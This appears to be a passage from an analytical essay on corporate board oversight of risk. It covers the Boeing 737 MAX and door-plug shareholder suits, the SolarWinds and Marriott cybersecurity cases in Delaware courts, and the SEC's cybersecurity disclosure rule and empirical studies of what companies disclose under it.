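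The board first met on November 23, in an optional phone call, and nobody took minutes. In its talking points, management explained MCAS but presented the planned fix as an extra safety improvement. At the regular December meeting, the directors spent five minutes on a legal memo that covered the crash and five on eight business items, including MAX delivery delays. On February 25, 2019, they decided to delay any investigation of their own at least until the regulators had finished. Thirteen days later a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the fleet that week.

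In the directors' defense, bad maintenance or pilot error can also bring down a plane, and the FAA, which knew more than they did, let the MAX keep flying. According to the talking points for the November call, the agency's acting head considered the plane safe. But the directors had read a detailed public allegation about MCAS, and the only person contradicting it was the chief executive, who had every reason to protect the plane. They could easily have asked the chief engineer for the company's own risk assessment, and he could have shown them an alarming number. The shareholders found no sign that any director sought more written information about MCAS. Muilenburg later acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the fleet after the first crash.

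### Why the first suit survived

Zurn compared Boeing with Blue Bell, the ice cream company in *Marchand*, and found the same gaps. No board committee was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee dealt mostly with financial risk and never discussed the MAX's safety between the start of the plane's development and its grounding. The full board set aside no regular time for safety, and managers were not required to report on it. Boeing's lawyers pointed to presentations that called safety an "enduring value" and to the board's interest in the plane's FAA certification. Zurn thought the directors had followed the certification mainly to find out when Boeing could sell the plane.

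Zurn also had to find reason to think that the directors knew they were falling short, and the shareholders had unusually direct evidence. Five days after the second crash, Collins proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He reminded David Calhoun, then the lead director, that every board meeting at Medtronic, where both had been directors, began with product safety. Calhoun later told newspapers that Boeing's board had met "very, very quickly" after the first crash and had considered grounding the MAX. Neither was true. Zurn inferred that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

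An email written after the second crash is weaker evidence of what its author thought before the first than an earlier email would be. Uncomfortably, the best evidence against the board came from the director who pushed hardest for safety. Even he wanted to word the proposal carefully so that nobody would think the directors had lost confidence in management.

Zurn also accepted that the first crash was a red flag that the board ignored. The directors could read about it in the news, whereas most warnings have to travel up through the company. Research on near misses finds that airlines do learn from accidents, so a crash should be among the hardest warnings to discount, but the directors treated it as an anomaly and a public relations problem.

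### What Boeing agreed to change

The parties settled in November 2021, two months after the ruling. Insurers for Boeing's directors and executives paid the company $237.5 million, less the lawyers' fees, according to The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit*. Lieff Cabraser, a firm that represented the shareholders, calls it the largest cash settlement of an oversight case in a Delaware court. The settlement was only about 1 percent of the $22.5 billion or more that Boeing had estimated the crashes would cost.

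The company also accepted, or promised to keep, several changes to its governance:

- an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, to oversee the safety of Boeing's products from design to delivery and maintenance
- at least three directors who know about aviation, engineering or product safety
- a safety organization within the company that reports to the chief engineer and to the committee, with set reports to the committee and the full board
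- different people as chief executive and chair of the board
- an ombudsperson, for five years, to whom employees can take safety concerns.

The ombudsperson is there to get warnings past managers who might stop them. Under the settlement, quoted in Ombuds Blog (2021), the ombudsperson meets privately with the safety committee at least once a year. They can also go straight to the committee at any time if management isn't dealing with a problem.

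The lawsuit only partly explains the reform. The board created the safety committee in August 2019, before shareholders filed the first of these suits. The Department of Justice listed the committee among Boeing's completed improvements in a January 2021 agreement that let the company avoid trial on a fraud charge. The lawsuit's settlement made some voluntary changes mandatory and required additional ones.

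### The missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, flew off a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX as it climbed through almost 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely.

The plane's body had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with faulty rivets. To replace them, workers at Boeing's factory had to open the plug, which meant removing four bolts, and nobody put the bolts back. Any one of the four could have prevented the accident, according to Michigan Public (2025). Boeing required a record whenever workers removed a part, which would have prompted an inspection, but nobody made a record on this job. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air accidents, found that none of Boeing's specialists in opening and closing these plugs was working when the plug was closed.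 The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) also faults the FAA for failing to make sure that Boeing fixed "repetitive and systemic" problems with its handling of removed parts.

This time the directors reacted quickly. The safety committee met within a day and twice more in the following week. By then it had planned for some of its members to join a factory inspection, which took place on January 18. After the Lion Air crash, the board had taken 25 days to arrange an optional phone call.

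### What the reformed board received

Shareholders sued again, and the court dismissed the case on August 13, 2026 (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). This time the directors clearly had a reporting system. The board met at least every two months and discussed airplane safety at every meeting, where management presented the commercial airplane division's safety and quality risks. The chief safety officer reported twice a year.

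The safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, or about once every six weeks. It received four kinds of report:

- Risk register reports tracked known safety and quality problems, with figures and the steps managers were taking.
- In-service safety reports described recent incidents on Boeing planes and what had caused them. Boeing's aim was to tell directors about serious ones within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable.
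- Implementation reports covered the company's safety management system, including Speak Up, its channel for employees' concerns.
- Special attention reports dealt with anything else the committee needed to know, such as how often workers had to redo a job.

The audit committee also received a yearly report on the company's main legal compliance risks.

Many of these papers gave directors candid accounts of a workforce left inexperienced after the pandemic, defects in Spirit's parts, and repairs that were delaying production. They also described tools and debris left inside planes, and pressure on the Boeing employees who check planes on the FAA's behalf. The papers included a plan for nearly every problem. One measure against debris was to hide objects on planes and see whether inspectors found them. For Spirit, the board approved a $100 million investment in October 2023.

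### Four conditions for a red flag

The shareholders spent 95 pages of their complaint on these reports and argued that the board had ignored dozens of red flags. Zurn thought this would punish directors for asking to be informed. She didn't set out a numbered test, but Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) draws four conditions from her reasoning. A report is a red flag only if:

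1. it actually reaches the directors
2. it signals lawbreaking or serious coming harm so clearly that the need to act is evident
3. the directors consciously ignore it
4. it is closely connected to the harm that follows.

Yim, Cohen and Weiden (2026) count the conditions a little differently in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. Their fourth is that the warning must concern more than routine business risk.

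A warning has to meet every condition, and the warnings at Boeing failed for different reasons.

| What the directors heard about | Why Zurn did not count it as a red flag | Connection to the door plug |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced workers, supplier defects, repairs done out of sequence | These were general business risks | Workers without experience of door plugs were repairing a supplier's defect |
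| FAA letters and notices about compliance | The complaint didn't show that directors knew what they concerned | Some FAA actions concerned the removal of parts, the process that failed |
| Workers wrongly stamping production steps as complete | Managers were working on it and told directors so | Also a failure of production records |
| Debris, unapproved parts, poor control of tools, pressure on inspectors | The complaint didn't tie them to the accident | None alleged |

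The FAA letters are the most troubling case. Prosecutors later stated that the FAA had acted against Boeing many times since 2019 over its policy on removals. The board's compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 disclosed that the company had received letters of investigation and notices of formal action. But the shareholders couldn't show that anyone had told the directors what the letters were about, so legally the directors had not received a red flag. A director could have asked, but under this test a vague report that nobody follows up protects the board better than a specific one would have.

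The shareholders also argued that the board had set production targets that Boeing couldn't meet safely. Zurn replied that the shareholders hadn't claimed the targets broke any law, and that management had delayed its planned increases several times when problems arose. She contrasted Boeing with Massey Energy, a mining company whose chief executive, according to an earlier complaint, had knowingly flouted safety laws to cut costs.

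### Why a plan can show good faith without showing control

The stamping reports are the clearest example of this. Managers told the safety committee in 2022 that workers were certifying production steps incorrectly. They rated the risk as moderate and said their response included studying the causes, mandatory training, simpler instructions and better tools for seeing what was happening on the factory floor. According to the 2023 report, errors had stayed level since 2021, the work had not yet produced "meaningful improvement", and employees were confused about the process. The new response was largely the same as the old one, with more training, more communication and better visibility.

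Zurn saw managers working through a problem step by step, and no sign that the board had to intervene. This is reasonable as a judgment about good faith. Directors who hear a sensible plan can honestly believe that the company is dealing with the problem, and that belief is enough to defeat the claim.

The directors may have sincerely believed that the plan would reduce errors, but that doesn't show they should still have believed it after the second report. Suppose, using invented numbers, that directors start out 70 percent confident that a plan will reduce errors. If a plan that works has a 30 percent chance of showing no improvement in a given year, and a plan that doesn't work has a 90 percent chance, then one year without improvement should lower their confidence to 44 percent, and a second should lower it to 21 percent. Directors who are still 70 percent confident after two such years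 are giving the reports too little weight.

Directors can learn from a plan that managers have noticed a problem and intend to act. To learn whether the risk is under control, directors need a measurement that could come out badly, a limit, and a decision about what happens if the company exceeds it. The debris reports had the first two, and they showed debris above Boeing's own limit. The stamping reports showed a flat trend. The failure that mattered most involved removal records, and for those the complaint identified nothing more precise than the FAA letters.

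Some measurements also need interpreting. In December 2023 the committee heard that employees had made fewer Speak Up reports that year than the year before. The drop could mean that there were fewer problems or that workers had given up on reporting them.

The NTSB's accident investigators found the same weakness below board level. They concluded that Boeing's safety management system had been inadequate for the two years before the blowout and had not identified risks before they caused trouble. *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* recommends that Boeing change its process to find the root causes of such failures and evaluate whether its corrections work. The committee's risk register relied on the safety management system, so directors could have read every page carefully and still have had a poor understanding of conditions in the factory.

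Investigators do have the benefit of hindsight. Before January 2024 the directors were hearing about at least seven kinds of manufacturing problem, and they had no indication that a removed part would be the one to make the news. Boeing's lawyers argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and Zurn agreed. That is fair as a point about the lawsuit, but it also describes how directors can come to take warnings less seriously. When managers present every problem in the same format with a plan attached, a dangerous one looks like the rest. Directors can ask managers to rank the problems and to say which plans have failed.

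### Does the law reward engagement or paperwork?

Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, see the ruling as encouraging for conscientious boards. Their firm represented Boeing and its directors, but they have a good argument. The reformed board had directors with relevant expertise, heard a lot of bad news, put money into its weakest supplier and met at once when something went wrong. If courts treated each piece of bad news as evidence of disloyalty, directors would have reason to ask for less of it, and companies would drift back toward telling their boards little, as Boeing did in 2018.

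Other lawyers' advice supports a less flattering reading. Wachtell Lipton (2026) describes a good-faith effort, "appropriately documented", as protection from liability. Debevoise notes that Boeing benefited from having recorded a diagnosis, a person responsible and a response for each risk. A company can follow that advice without making its planes safer. This can happen without cynicism, because managers who know that directors expect a plan will write one, and directors who see a plan will feel they've done their job.

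Documentation has some value, since a named person has to answer for each problem and later directors can check what earlier ones were promised. But the ruling gives boards a stronger incentive to record a response than to find out whether it worked. An earlier case suggests that Delaware judges may sometimes be stricter about slow fixes. In 2025, Yim and colleagues report, the head of the Court of Chancery let a claim proceed against directors of Regions Bank who took a year and a half to end an unlawful practice. She also accepted that several warnings might together amount to a red flag. However, Regions' directors had allegedly delayed on purpose, to find other revenue first, and Boeing's shareholders had no such evidence of motive.

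Neither ruling settles which reading is right. In 2021 Zurn decided only that the shareholders had alleged enough to continue, and the directors settled without any finding against them. In 2026 she decided that the new complaint didn't allege enough. She had no testimony about whether directors challenged the flat stamping figures or asked what the FAA's letters said, which would reveal a lot about how engaged they were. Evidence may still come out in federal court, where shareholders accuse Boeing of overstating its commitment to safety. But in July 2026 an appeals court stopped one of those suits from going ahead as a class action, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026).

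The blowout was also a different kind of failure from the one in 2018. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) describes the shareholders' theory that a company that fails again after reforming should face stiffer liability. The crashes came from a design decision and its software, though, while the blowout came from a botched repair in a factory. Neither the blowout nor the better reporting shows whether the new committee would have caught MCAS. But manufacturing was part of the committee's job, and the accidents were alike in that MCAS relied on one sensor and the inspection of the door plug relied on one worker filling in a record.

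## SolarWinds and the line between lawbreaking and business risk

Blue Bell and Boeing both had to follow detailed safety laws and answer to government inspectors. SolarWinds, a software company, faced a risk that almost everybody considered serious, but the shareholders who sued its directors after a huge cyberattack couldn't find a law that told the company how to protect its systems. Judge Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022). The facts in his opinion come mostly from the shareholders' complaint and have not been tested at trial.

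### One briefing in 26 months

SolarWinds earned all of its revenue by selling software that companies and government agencies used to manage their computer systems. Its main product, Orion, needed access to a customer's systems, so anyone who installed it was relying on SolarWinds' security as well as their own.

As early as January 2019, according to the complaint, Russian hackers got into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion. They hid malicious code in Orion's updates. Once customers installed the updates, the hackers used the code to get into their systems and steal emails and other confidential material. SolarWinds found out in December 2020. The company said the attack affected up to 18,000 customers, and according to the complaint, the Pentagon was one of them. SolarWinds's shares fell by almost 40 percent.

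SolarWinds listed its shares in October 2018, 26 months before it discovered the attack. The board made its audit committee and its nominating and corporate governance committee responsible for cybersecurity. In February 2019, three managers briefed the governance committee. They said the risk was serious because the company had so many customers and its software had access to their systems, but that hackers had so far treated the company only as a "target of opportunity". They also reported that staff had used the company's security incident process 94 times in 2018.

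The committee discussed the briefing, and in April it added cyber and data security to the risks its charter required it to discuss with management. The briefing slides had also listed a risk discussion for "January", probably January 2020, with cybersecurity as the example, but that discussion never took place. The full board didn't discuss cybersecurity between October 2018 and the discovery of the attack, and neither committee reported to it on the subject. In January 2021, within weeks of the discovery, the board created a technology and cybersecurity committee.

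The board's oversight may have been slightly better than the complaint suggests. The shareholders alleged that the audit committee never discussed cybersecurity, but after they sued, the company produced minutes showing that the committee had discussed it in April 2020. The company should have handed them over earlier. Glasscock didn't decide whether he could consider the minutes, because they wouldn't have changed the result.

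The directors seem to have asked too little about the 94 incidents. The number could mean that the company's defences worked, or that hackers kept getting close and the company had been lucky. The research on near misses suggests that people tend to treat the second case like the first. A director could have asked how many of the 94 the defences had stopped. The minutes quoted in the opinion don't show whether anyone did, and record only that a "discussion ensued".

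### Where the warnings stopped

The complaint describes several earlier warnings, most of which went no further than the people who first received them.

| Warning | Who received it | What the directors heard |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017: the company's cybersecurity strategist gives a presentation on its security failings | Technology and marketing executives | Nothing, as far as the complaint shows |
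| Later in 2017: he resigns by email and complains that the company hasn't made the changes he asked for | The chief marketing officer | Nothing, as far as the complaint shows |
| February 2019: managers brief the governance committee | At least four directors | The full board received no report |
| November 2019: an outsider points out the password "solarwinds123", which the company had used since as early as 2017 | The information technology team | Nothing, as far as the complaint shows |

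The password became the best-known detail of the case, but it is weak evidence of what caused the attack. Bessette, Biles, Highful and colleagues (2023), the lawyers for the company and its directors, wrote in their *Appellees' Answering Brief* that staff used it only in a testing environment and replaced it promptly, and that it had nothing to do with the attack. Still, the password seems to have lasted about two years until an outsider noticed it, which suggests that nobody inside the company was checking. That lack of checking would have been worth reporting to a board committee, even though a board doesn't need to hear about every bad password.

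The shareholders also accused SolarWinds of cutting its security spending, failing to divide its networks properly, and telling customers to turn off antivirus scans and firewalls to use Orion. Glasscock treated these as business decisions rather than red flags.

### Why the court dismissed the suit

Glasscock agreed that cybersecurity is "mission critical" for companies that provide services online. The same phrase had helped shareholders win the Blue Bell case. SolarWinds' shareholders accused eight of the company's eleven directors, but they still had to show that at least half the board probably faced liability for bad faith, not just carelessness, which the company's charter excused.

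Delaware law recognises three kinds of bad faith by directors. One is acting for a purpose other than the company's good, which the shareholders didn't allege. Another is intending to break positive law, meaning statutes and regulations in force. The shareholders' best evidence on this point was 2018 guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which said companies must have effective controls over what they disclose about cyber risk. Glasscock replied that the guidance concerned what a company tells investors and didn't establish how it must protect its systems. The New York Stock Exchange had also published a cybersecurity guide, but it wasn't binding.

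The third kind of bad faith is deliberately failing to act despite a known duty. Glasscock assumed, without deciding, that the directors had such a duty for cybersecurity. The remaining question was whether they had ignored red flags or lacked a reporting system, the two usual ways to show bad faith.

Glasscock found no red flags. The 2017 complaints and the password had never reached the directors. The 2019 briefing had reached them, but he called it "an instance of oversight", and it contained no warning of an imminent attack and no request for the board to act. The shareholders also relied on general warnings to the software industry. He presumed that ignoring those warnings was bad practice, but it didn't prove bad faith.

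The reporting system was a closer question. Glasscock thought that 26 months without a report on cybersecurity should have concerned a prudent director, and he called the committees' reporting to the board "subpar". But both committees were genuine, and one had discussed cybersecurity. The complaint didn't identify anything the committees knew and should have reported, or explain how reporting it would have helped. SolarWinds was also adjusting to being a public company and then dealing with the pandemic. To Glasscock this looked like inattention, which wasn't enough for liability because the law required the directors' failure to be deliberate.

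I think he applied the test correctly, but the case shows how little a board has to do to pass it. Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety and no minutes about listeria, while SolarWinds' board had two committee charters and, leaving aside the disputed minutes, one presentation. Adding a risk to a committee's charter takes almost no effort, and the managers who gave the presentation did most of the work on it.

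### What the court left open

It would be a mistake to cite the ruling as holding that directors have no duty to oversee cybersecurity. Glasscock left three questions undecided:

- whether the oversight duty covers business risk at all (no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor it, but he could imagine an extreme case)
- whether a crime by outsiders is connected closely enough to what the board did or failed to do
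- whether directors have a "known duty" to act on cybersecurity.

He didn't need to answer them, because the shareholders hadn't shown bad faith and would have lost anyway.

### From Citigroup to Marriott

The distinction between lawbreaking and business risk draws heavily on the 2009 ruling on Citigroup's subprime losses. In the passages Glasscock quotes, the court said it was "almost impossible" for a judge with hindsight to tell whether directors had evaluated a risk properly. If shareholders could win by showing that a board had failed to monitor business risk, judges would have to make that judgment.

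A business makes money by taking risks, and a bet on mortgages can be sensible and still fail. But directors aren't allowed to break the law, however profitable it looks. A statute also sets the standard before anything goes wrong, so the judge doesn't have to invent one afterwards.

Later rulings kept the distinction but left open whether the duty covers business risk. In a 2011 case about Goldman Sachs, the Court of Chancery said it had not definitively decided the question. In a 2019 case about the drug company Clovis Oncology, it distinguished a company's compliance with the law from the risks inherent in its business plan.

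Cybersecurity is an awkward fit for the category of business risk. A bank takes on mortgage risk because it expects to earn something from it, whereas a software company earns nothing from being easy to hack. But security costs money and slows down other work, and no company can make itself perfectly safe. Deciding how much security is enough does look like an ordinary business judgment.

A case involving the hotel company Marriott tested the distinction between lawbreaking and business risk a year before the SolarWinds case did. In 2016 Marriott's board ranked cybersecurity as the company's biggest risk. That September Marriott completed its $13 billion purchase of Starwood, another hotel group, but the board had not ordered a specific review of Starwood's cybersecurity. Hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation system since 2014. Marriott discovered them in September 2018, and in November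 it announced that they had exposed the personal information of up to 500 million guests (Will (2021), in *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson*).

In February 2017 managers warned the directors that Starwood didn't require its hotels to follow the payment card industry's security standards, or to replace card numbers with harmless codes. The managers said they would start fixing the second problem immediately. The full board's next update on cybersecurity came a year later.

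Judge Lori Will dismissed the suit. The payment card standards came from the card companies and had no legal force, and nobody had told the directors that Marriott was breaking a law. In hindsight, she thought, the repair plan had probably been too slow, but a failed attempt to fix a problem generally isn't bad faith. She also wrote that corporate governance "must evolve" as cyber risks grow and the law on them develops, but added that the growing risk doesn't make an oversight claim any easier to bring.

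She never decided whether the board should have looked harder at Starwood before buying it, because the shareholder brought that part of the claim too late, in December 2019, more than three years after the purchase. A time limit like this is a particular problem with technical risks that stay hidden, since Marriott took two of those three years to find the hackers.

The European Union's data protection regulation became enforceable only in 2018, when the hackers had already been in Marriott's system for almost four years. In 2020 the British data regulator fined Marriott £18.4 million under that regulation. But the fine didn't help the shareholder, because the complaint had no specific facts showing that directors knew of any violation.

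Marriott's directors heard about cyber risk repeatedly and brought in outside experts, while SolarWinds' full board heard nothing about it. Both boards won their cases at the same early stage, so the legal result doesn't show which of them took the threat more seriously.

### The appeal and the SEC's lawsuit

The SolarWinds shareholders appealed. Bessette and colleagues answered that the attackers worked for Russia's foreign intelligence service and had needed, by one estimate, at least a thousand engineers. The complaint gave no reason to think that more board meetings would have stopped them, and directors should not have to guarantee that a foreign state can't break in.

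That is a good argument about who should pay for the damage, but it doesn't show that the board gave cybersecurity enough attention. The claim that nothing could have helped also relies on hindsight, this time in the directors' favour, because in 2019 they didn't know who would attack. They should have been preparing for everyone from bored teenagers to foreign spies, and better defences would have stopped some of them.

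The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in May 2023. Its order in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (Valihura, 2023) adopts the lower court's reasons without adding any, so the three questions are still open.

That October the SEC brought its own case, accusing SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, of misleading investors about the company's security. Brown was one of the three managers who had briefed the governance committee in 2019. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over a security statement on the company's website.

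The rest of the case ended without a verdict, and the way it ended doesn't show whether the remaining claim was a good one. In July 2025 the two sides told the court they had settled in principle. On November 20 the SEC instead dropped the case for good, "in the exercise of its discretion", and said that this didn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case (SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025)). McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) points out that the filing doesn't explain what had changed since July. The SEC had earlier said it would go to trial, according to Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds*, and its new head of enforcement signed the dismissal. The defendants agreed not to ask for their legal fees.

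The SEC's suit may have affected how people within companies share warnings, even though it failed. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared it would discourage security chiefs from writing down weaknesses, because a regulator might later use the documents against them. In the shareholders' suit, most of the warnings didn't count legally because no director had received them, which gave directors a similar incentive not to ask about security problems. If security chiefs wrote down less and boards asked fewer questions, both would be a little safer in court, but their companies would be easier to attack.

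### Should the duty wait for a statute?

There are strong reasons to leave business risk to boards. Judges review decisions in hindsight, and they aren't security engineers. If they could hold directors personally liable for spending too little on security, boards would overspend on preventing whatever had most recently gone wrong at another company, and some good directors would refuse to serve.

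Waiting for a law also has some merit, because laws take years to make and people can use that time to find out which early warnings are sound. If boards had a duty to act on every specialist's alarm, judges would look back after a disaster and pick out the alarm that happened to be right.

New threats usually arrive before any statute covers them. Specialists notice a danger first. Accidents may follow, then official guidance, and only later a binding rule. The SEC issued guidance on cyber disclosure in 2018 but no binding rule until 2023, well after the SolarWinds attack. Once a statute exists, a regulator is often enforcing it, and directors have reasons besides the oversight duty to pay attention. The oversight duty is weakest before then, when the board may be the only check on management.

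Directors do have other incentives, since a 40 percent fall in the share price hurts and customers can leave. But these are too weak when outsiders bear most of the harm. Suppose a software company faces a 2 percent chance this year of an attack that would cost it $500 million and its customers $4.5 billion, and a $30 million fix would halve that chance. The fix would cut the company's expected losses by $5 million and total expected losses by $50 million. A board that counts only the company's losses will turn it down, and a Delaware court will probably call that a business judgment. Customers' lawsuits might shift some of the loss back to the company, but probably not all of it.

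I don't think the hindsight argument fully answers this. It is a good reason for judges not to decide how much a company should have spent, but a weaker reason not to ask whether the full board received any report in 26 months on a risk central to the business. A judge can answer that from the minutes, without knowing about software or how the attack happened. Courts could require regular reports on such risks, whether or not a statute covered them, and still leave spending decisions to directors. The advice lawyers drew from the second Boeing ruling suggests that some boards would then hold meetings just for the record, but even at those meetings a director might ask a useful question.

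Boards may also respond to criticism that carries no penalty. Although the directors won the SolarWinds case, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell responded to the ruling by advising companies to make sure their full boards receive periodic cybersecurity reports. It added that in industries with binding cybersecurity rules, the same failure might count as a failure of legal compliance. AI statutes could put directors of AI companies in that position. Marriott's fine suggests the effect of such statutes may be limited, since shareholders would still have to show that the directors knew about the violation.

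## What companies disclose about cyber risk under a rule, and about AI risk without one

The lawsuits over Blue Bell, Boeing and SolarWinds reveal a lot about a few boards, but only after something had gone badly wrong. Annual reports reveal much less about each board, but they cover thousands of companies, most of which have had no disaster. Since the end of 2023, listed US companies have had to describe in these reports how their boards oversee cybersecurity, but no such rule covers AI. Comparing what companies disclose about each helps show how much an outsider can learn from what a company writes about its board or leaves out.

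### What the rule requires

The SEC regulates what listed companies tell investors. Its staff issued guidance on cyber risk in 2011 and the commissioners added more in 2018, but both documents only explained how existing rules applied. In July 2023 the SEC (2023) adopted a binding rule, because it thought companies were still disclosing too little. Every year, a company must now describe:

- its processes, if it has any, for finding, assessing and managing material cyber risks
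- whether such risks have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to
- how the board oversees these risks
- what part management plays in assessing and managing them.

The rule also covers individual attacks. Once a company decides that a cyber incident is material, it has four business days to report publicly what happened and its likely impact. The US attorney general can allow a delay if immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

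Information is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. The four days start when the company decides that an incident is material, so a company could delay disclosure by delaying that decision. The SEC foresaw this and proposed requiring companies to decide as soon as reasonably practicable after discovering an incident.

*Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026) uses AT&T to illustrate the different kinds of disclosure. In the risk section of its annual report, which existed before the rule, AT&T gave a warning that almost any company could write, that cyberattacks "may have a material adverse effect on our operations". In the new section, it explained that the board had assigned oversight of data security to its audit committee. Of the three disclosures, only the incident report AT&T filed in July 2024 told investors about an actual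 event. It revealed that hackers had copied records of customers' calls and texts that April.

The SEC justified the rule by citing evidence that companies "may be underreporting cybersecurity incidents". It also argued that attacks had become more common and more expensive, and that more of the economy depended on computers. These reasons give little direct support to the claim that boards underreact. Underreporting is a failure to inform investors, and a board can respond well to an attack while still preferring to keep it secret.

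The original proposal, from March 2022, would also have made companies disclose which directors had expertise in cybersecurity. The SEC received more than 150 comment letters on the whole proposal. Its own Investor Advisory Committee, which represents investors' interests, supported disclosing board oversight but asked the SEC to reconsider the expertise requirement. The SEC dropped that requirement, accepting that managers do most of the work of designing and running security, and that directors with broad experience of risk can oversee them without being specialists.

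Research on banks gives this some support, since strong risk managers seem to have protected banks better than expert directors did. But with the requirement, investors would have known which boards have to take technical reports on trust.

### What 3,440 companies wrote

Haapamäki and Sihvonen studied the first year of the new cybersecurity sections, in annual reports filed in 2024. They started with 5,248 reports and removed funds, shell companies and companies with too little financial data, which left 3,440. They measured each section in three ways:

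- Length is the number of words. The average was 739, and the middle half of companies wrote between 516 and 925.
- Redundancy, which they call bloat, is the share of the text that disappears when a language model summarises it. The average was 59 percent, so a typical section would shrink to about 300 words. An earlier study found 79 percent for the part of the annual report where managers discuss the company's results.
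- Specificity is the number of concrete details, such as names, dates and amounts, divided by the number of words. The average was about five per hundred words.

Specificity scores are easy to misread because a program counts details whether or not they matter. "In March the Audit Committee met our Chief Information Security Officer" would score well, while "Attackers could still use the weakness we found" would score close to zero, even though an investor would much rather know about the weakness.

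Size was one of the most consistent predictors of what companies wrote. Companies worth more than $10 billion averaged about 900 words, and those worth less than $10 million averaged about 500. The larger companies' text was also more specific and more redundant. Profitable companies and companies with more debt wrote longer and more specific sections. Where big institutions owned more of the shares, the text was longer and more redundant but no more specific. Companies also tended to match others in similar lines of business in length and detail.

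Companies whose boards had a risk committee wrote about 6 percent more words and gave more specifics. A technology committee made no measurable difference. A company with a risk committee has one more committee to name and describe, which by itself makes its disclosure longer and more specific, so the result doesn't show that risk committees oversee cybersecurity better.

Companies that had previously disclosed a cyberattack or reported serious weaknesses in their computer controls wrote sections about as long and as specific as everyone else's. Companies whose executives and analysts talked more about cyber risk on earnings calls wrote more, but not more specifically. Haapamäki and Sihvonen report in their abstract that being a technology company had no influence, but their regression shows that technology companies wrote about 11 percent more words, also without being more specific. All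 the factors together explained only 16 to 18 percent of the differences between companies.

Companies that had suffered an attack didn't stand out in these sections, as they should have if the sections reflected how seriously each board took the threat. Haapamäki and Sihvonen suggest this is because the rule requires every company to answer the same questions, which sets the same minimum for all. When disclosure was voluntary, a company that had been attacked had a reason to say more than others, to show that it was fixing the problem. This explanation seems plausible, and it means readers can't tell from the text which boards learned from an attack, though some surely did.

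Earlier research that the paper reviews found a similar pattern after the 2011 guidance. Before the guidance, few companies mentioned cyber risk in their annual reports, and those that did were more likely to suffer an attack later. Official pressure to disclose led many more companies to mention it, but this weakened the connection with later attacks and so made each mention less informative.

The 2023 rule led companies to disclose new material. Haapamäki and Sihvonen trained a program to sort sentences by topic and applied it to the older risk sections and the new cybersecurity sections. In 2023, the typical risk section had 25 sentences about cybersecurity. About 76 percent of such sentences described possible harm, and 1 percent described what the board did. In 2024, the risk section stayed almost the same, and the typical company added 29 sentences in the new section. About 20 percent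 of the text in that section concerned board oversight. By these averages, companies went from less than one sentence about the board to about six.

### What the largest companies say about their boards

*Cybersecurity Overview* (2024), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, gives the clearest picture of what companies claim their boards do. The firm read the new sections from 97 companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies.

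| What the company reports | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| The board or a committee receives reports on cybersecurity from management | 100% |
| It receives them regularly | 82% |
| A committee has the main responsibility for overseeing the risk | 66% |
| Some incidents or threats must go up to the board or committee | 61% |
| Some directors have experience in information security | 14% |

Of the companies that gave a committee all or part of the main responsibility, 78 percent chose the audit committee, which already oversees the accounts. Only 19 percent chose a risk committee.

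The 61 percent figure, the share of companies that disclose a rule for urgent warnings, bears most directly on whether warnings reach directors. Blue Bell had no such rule, and regular reports are a poor substitute for one in an emergency. The other 39 percent may have a rule and not mention it, but that would be an odd omission, since the SEC asked how management informs the board.

The 14 percent figure probably undercounts boards with expertise, because the final rule didn't require companies to disclose it. Gibson Dunn suggests that some companies volunteered this information because Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, considers it when rating companies' governance. Companies seem to disclose what they are asked about or rated on.

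Many companies answered the question about harm in cautious legal language. Forty percent of the companies stayed close to the rule's wording and reported no cyber risk that had materially affected them or was reasonably likely to. More than half of this group added that they were "not aware" of such a risk or did "not believe" there was one, and 44 percent warned that they couldn't guarantee this would remain true. Another 22 percent didn't answer the question in the new section, although most of them pointed readers to the risk section. By the end of November 2024, the SEC's staff had sent only five letters questioning companies' new sections, none of them to companies in this survey. Two of the letters just asked for a section the company had left out.

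Reports of actual incidents have been rare. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* cites a count by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, which found that 29 companies reported a material incident in the two years after the SEC clarified this part of the rule in 2024. In the same period, 50 companies used a separate, voluntary part of the form, which the SEC's staff had recommended for incidents that a company hadn't judged material. If the rule covers about as many companies as there were annual reports in Haapamäki and Sihvonen's starting sample (5,248), about one company in 360 reported a material incident each year.

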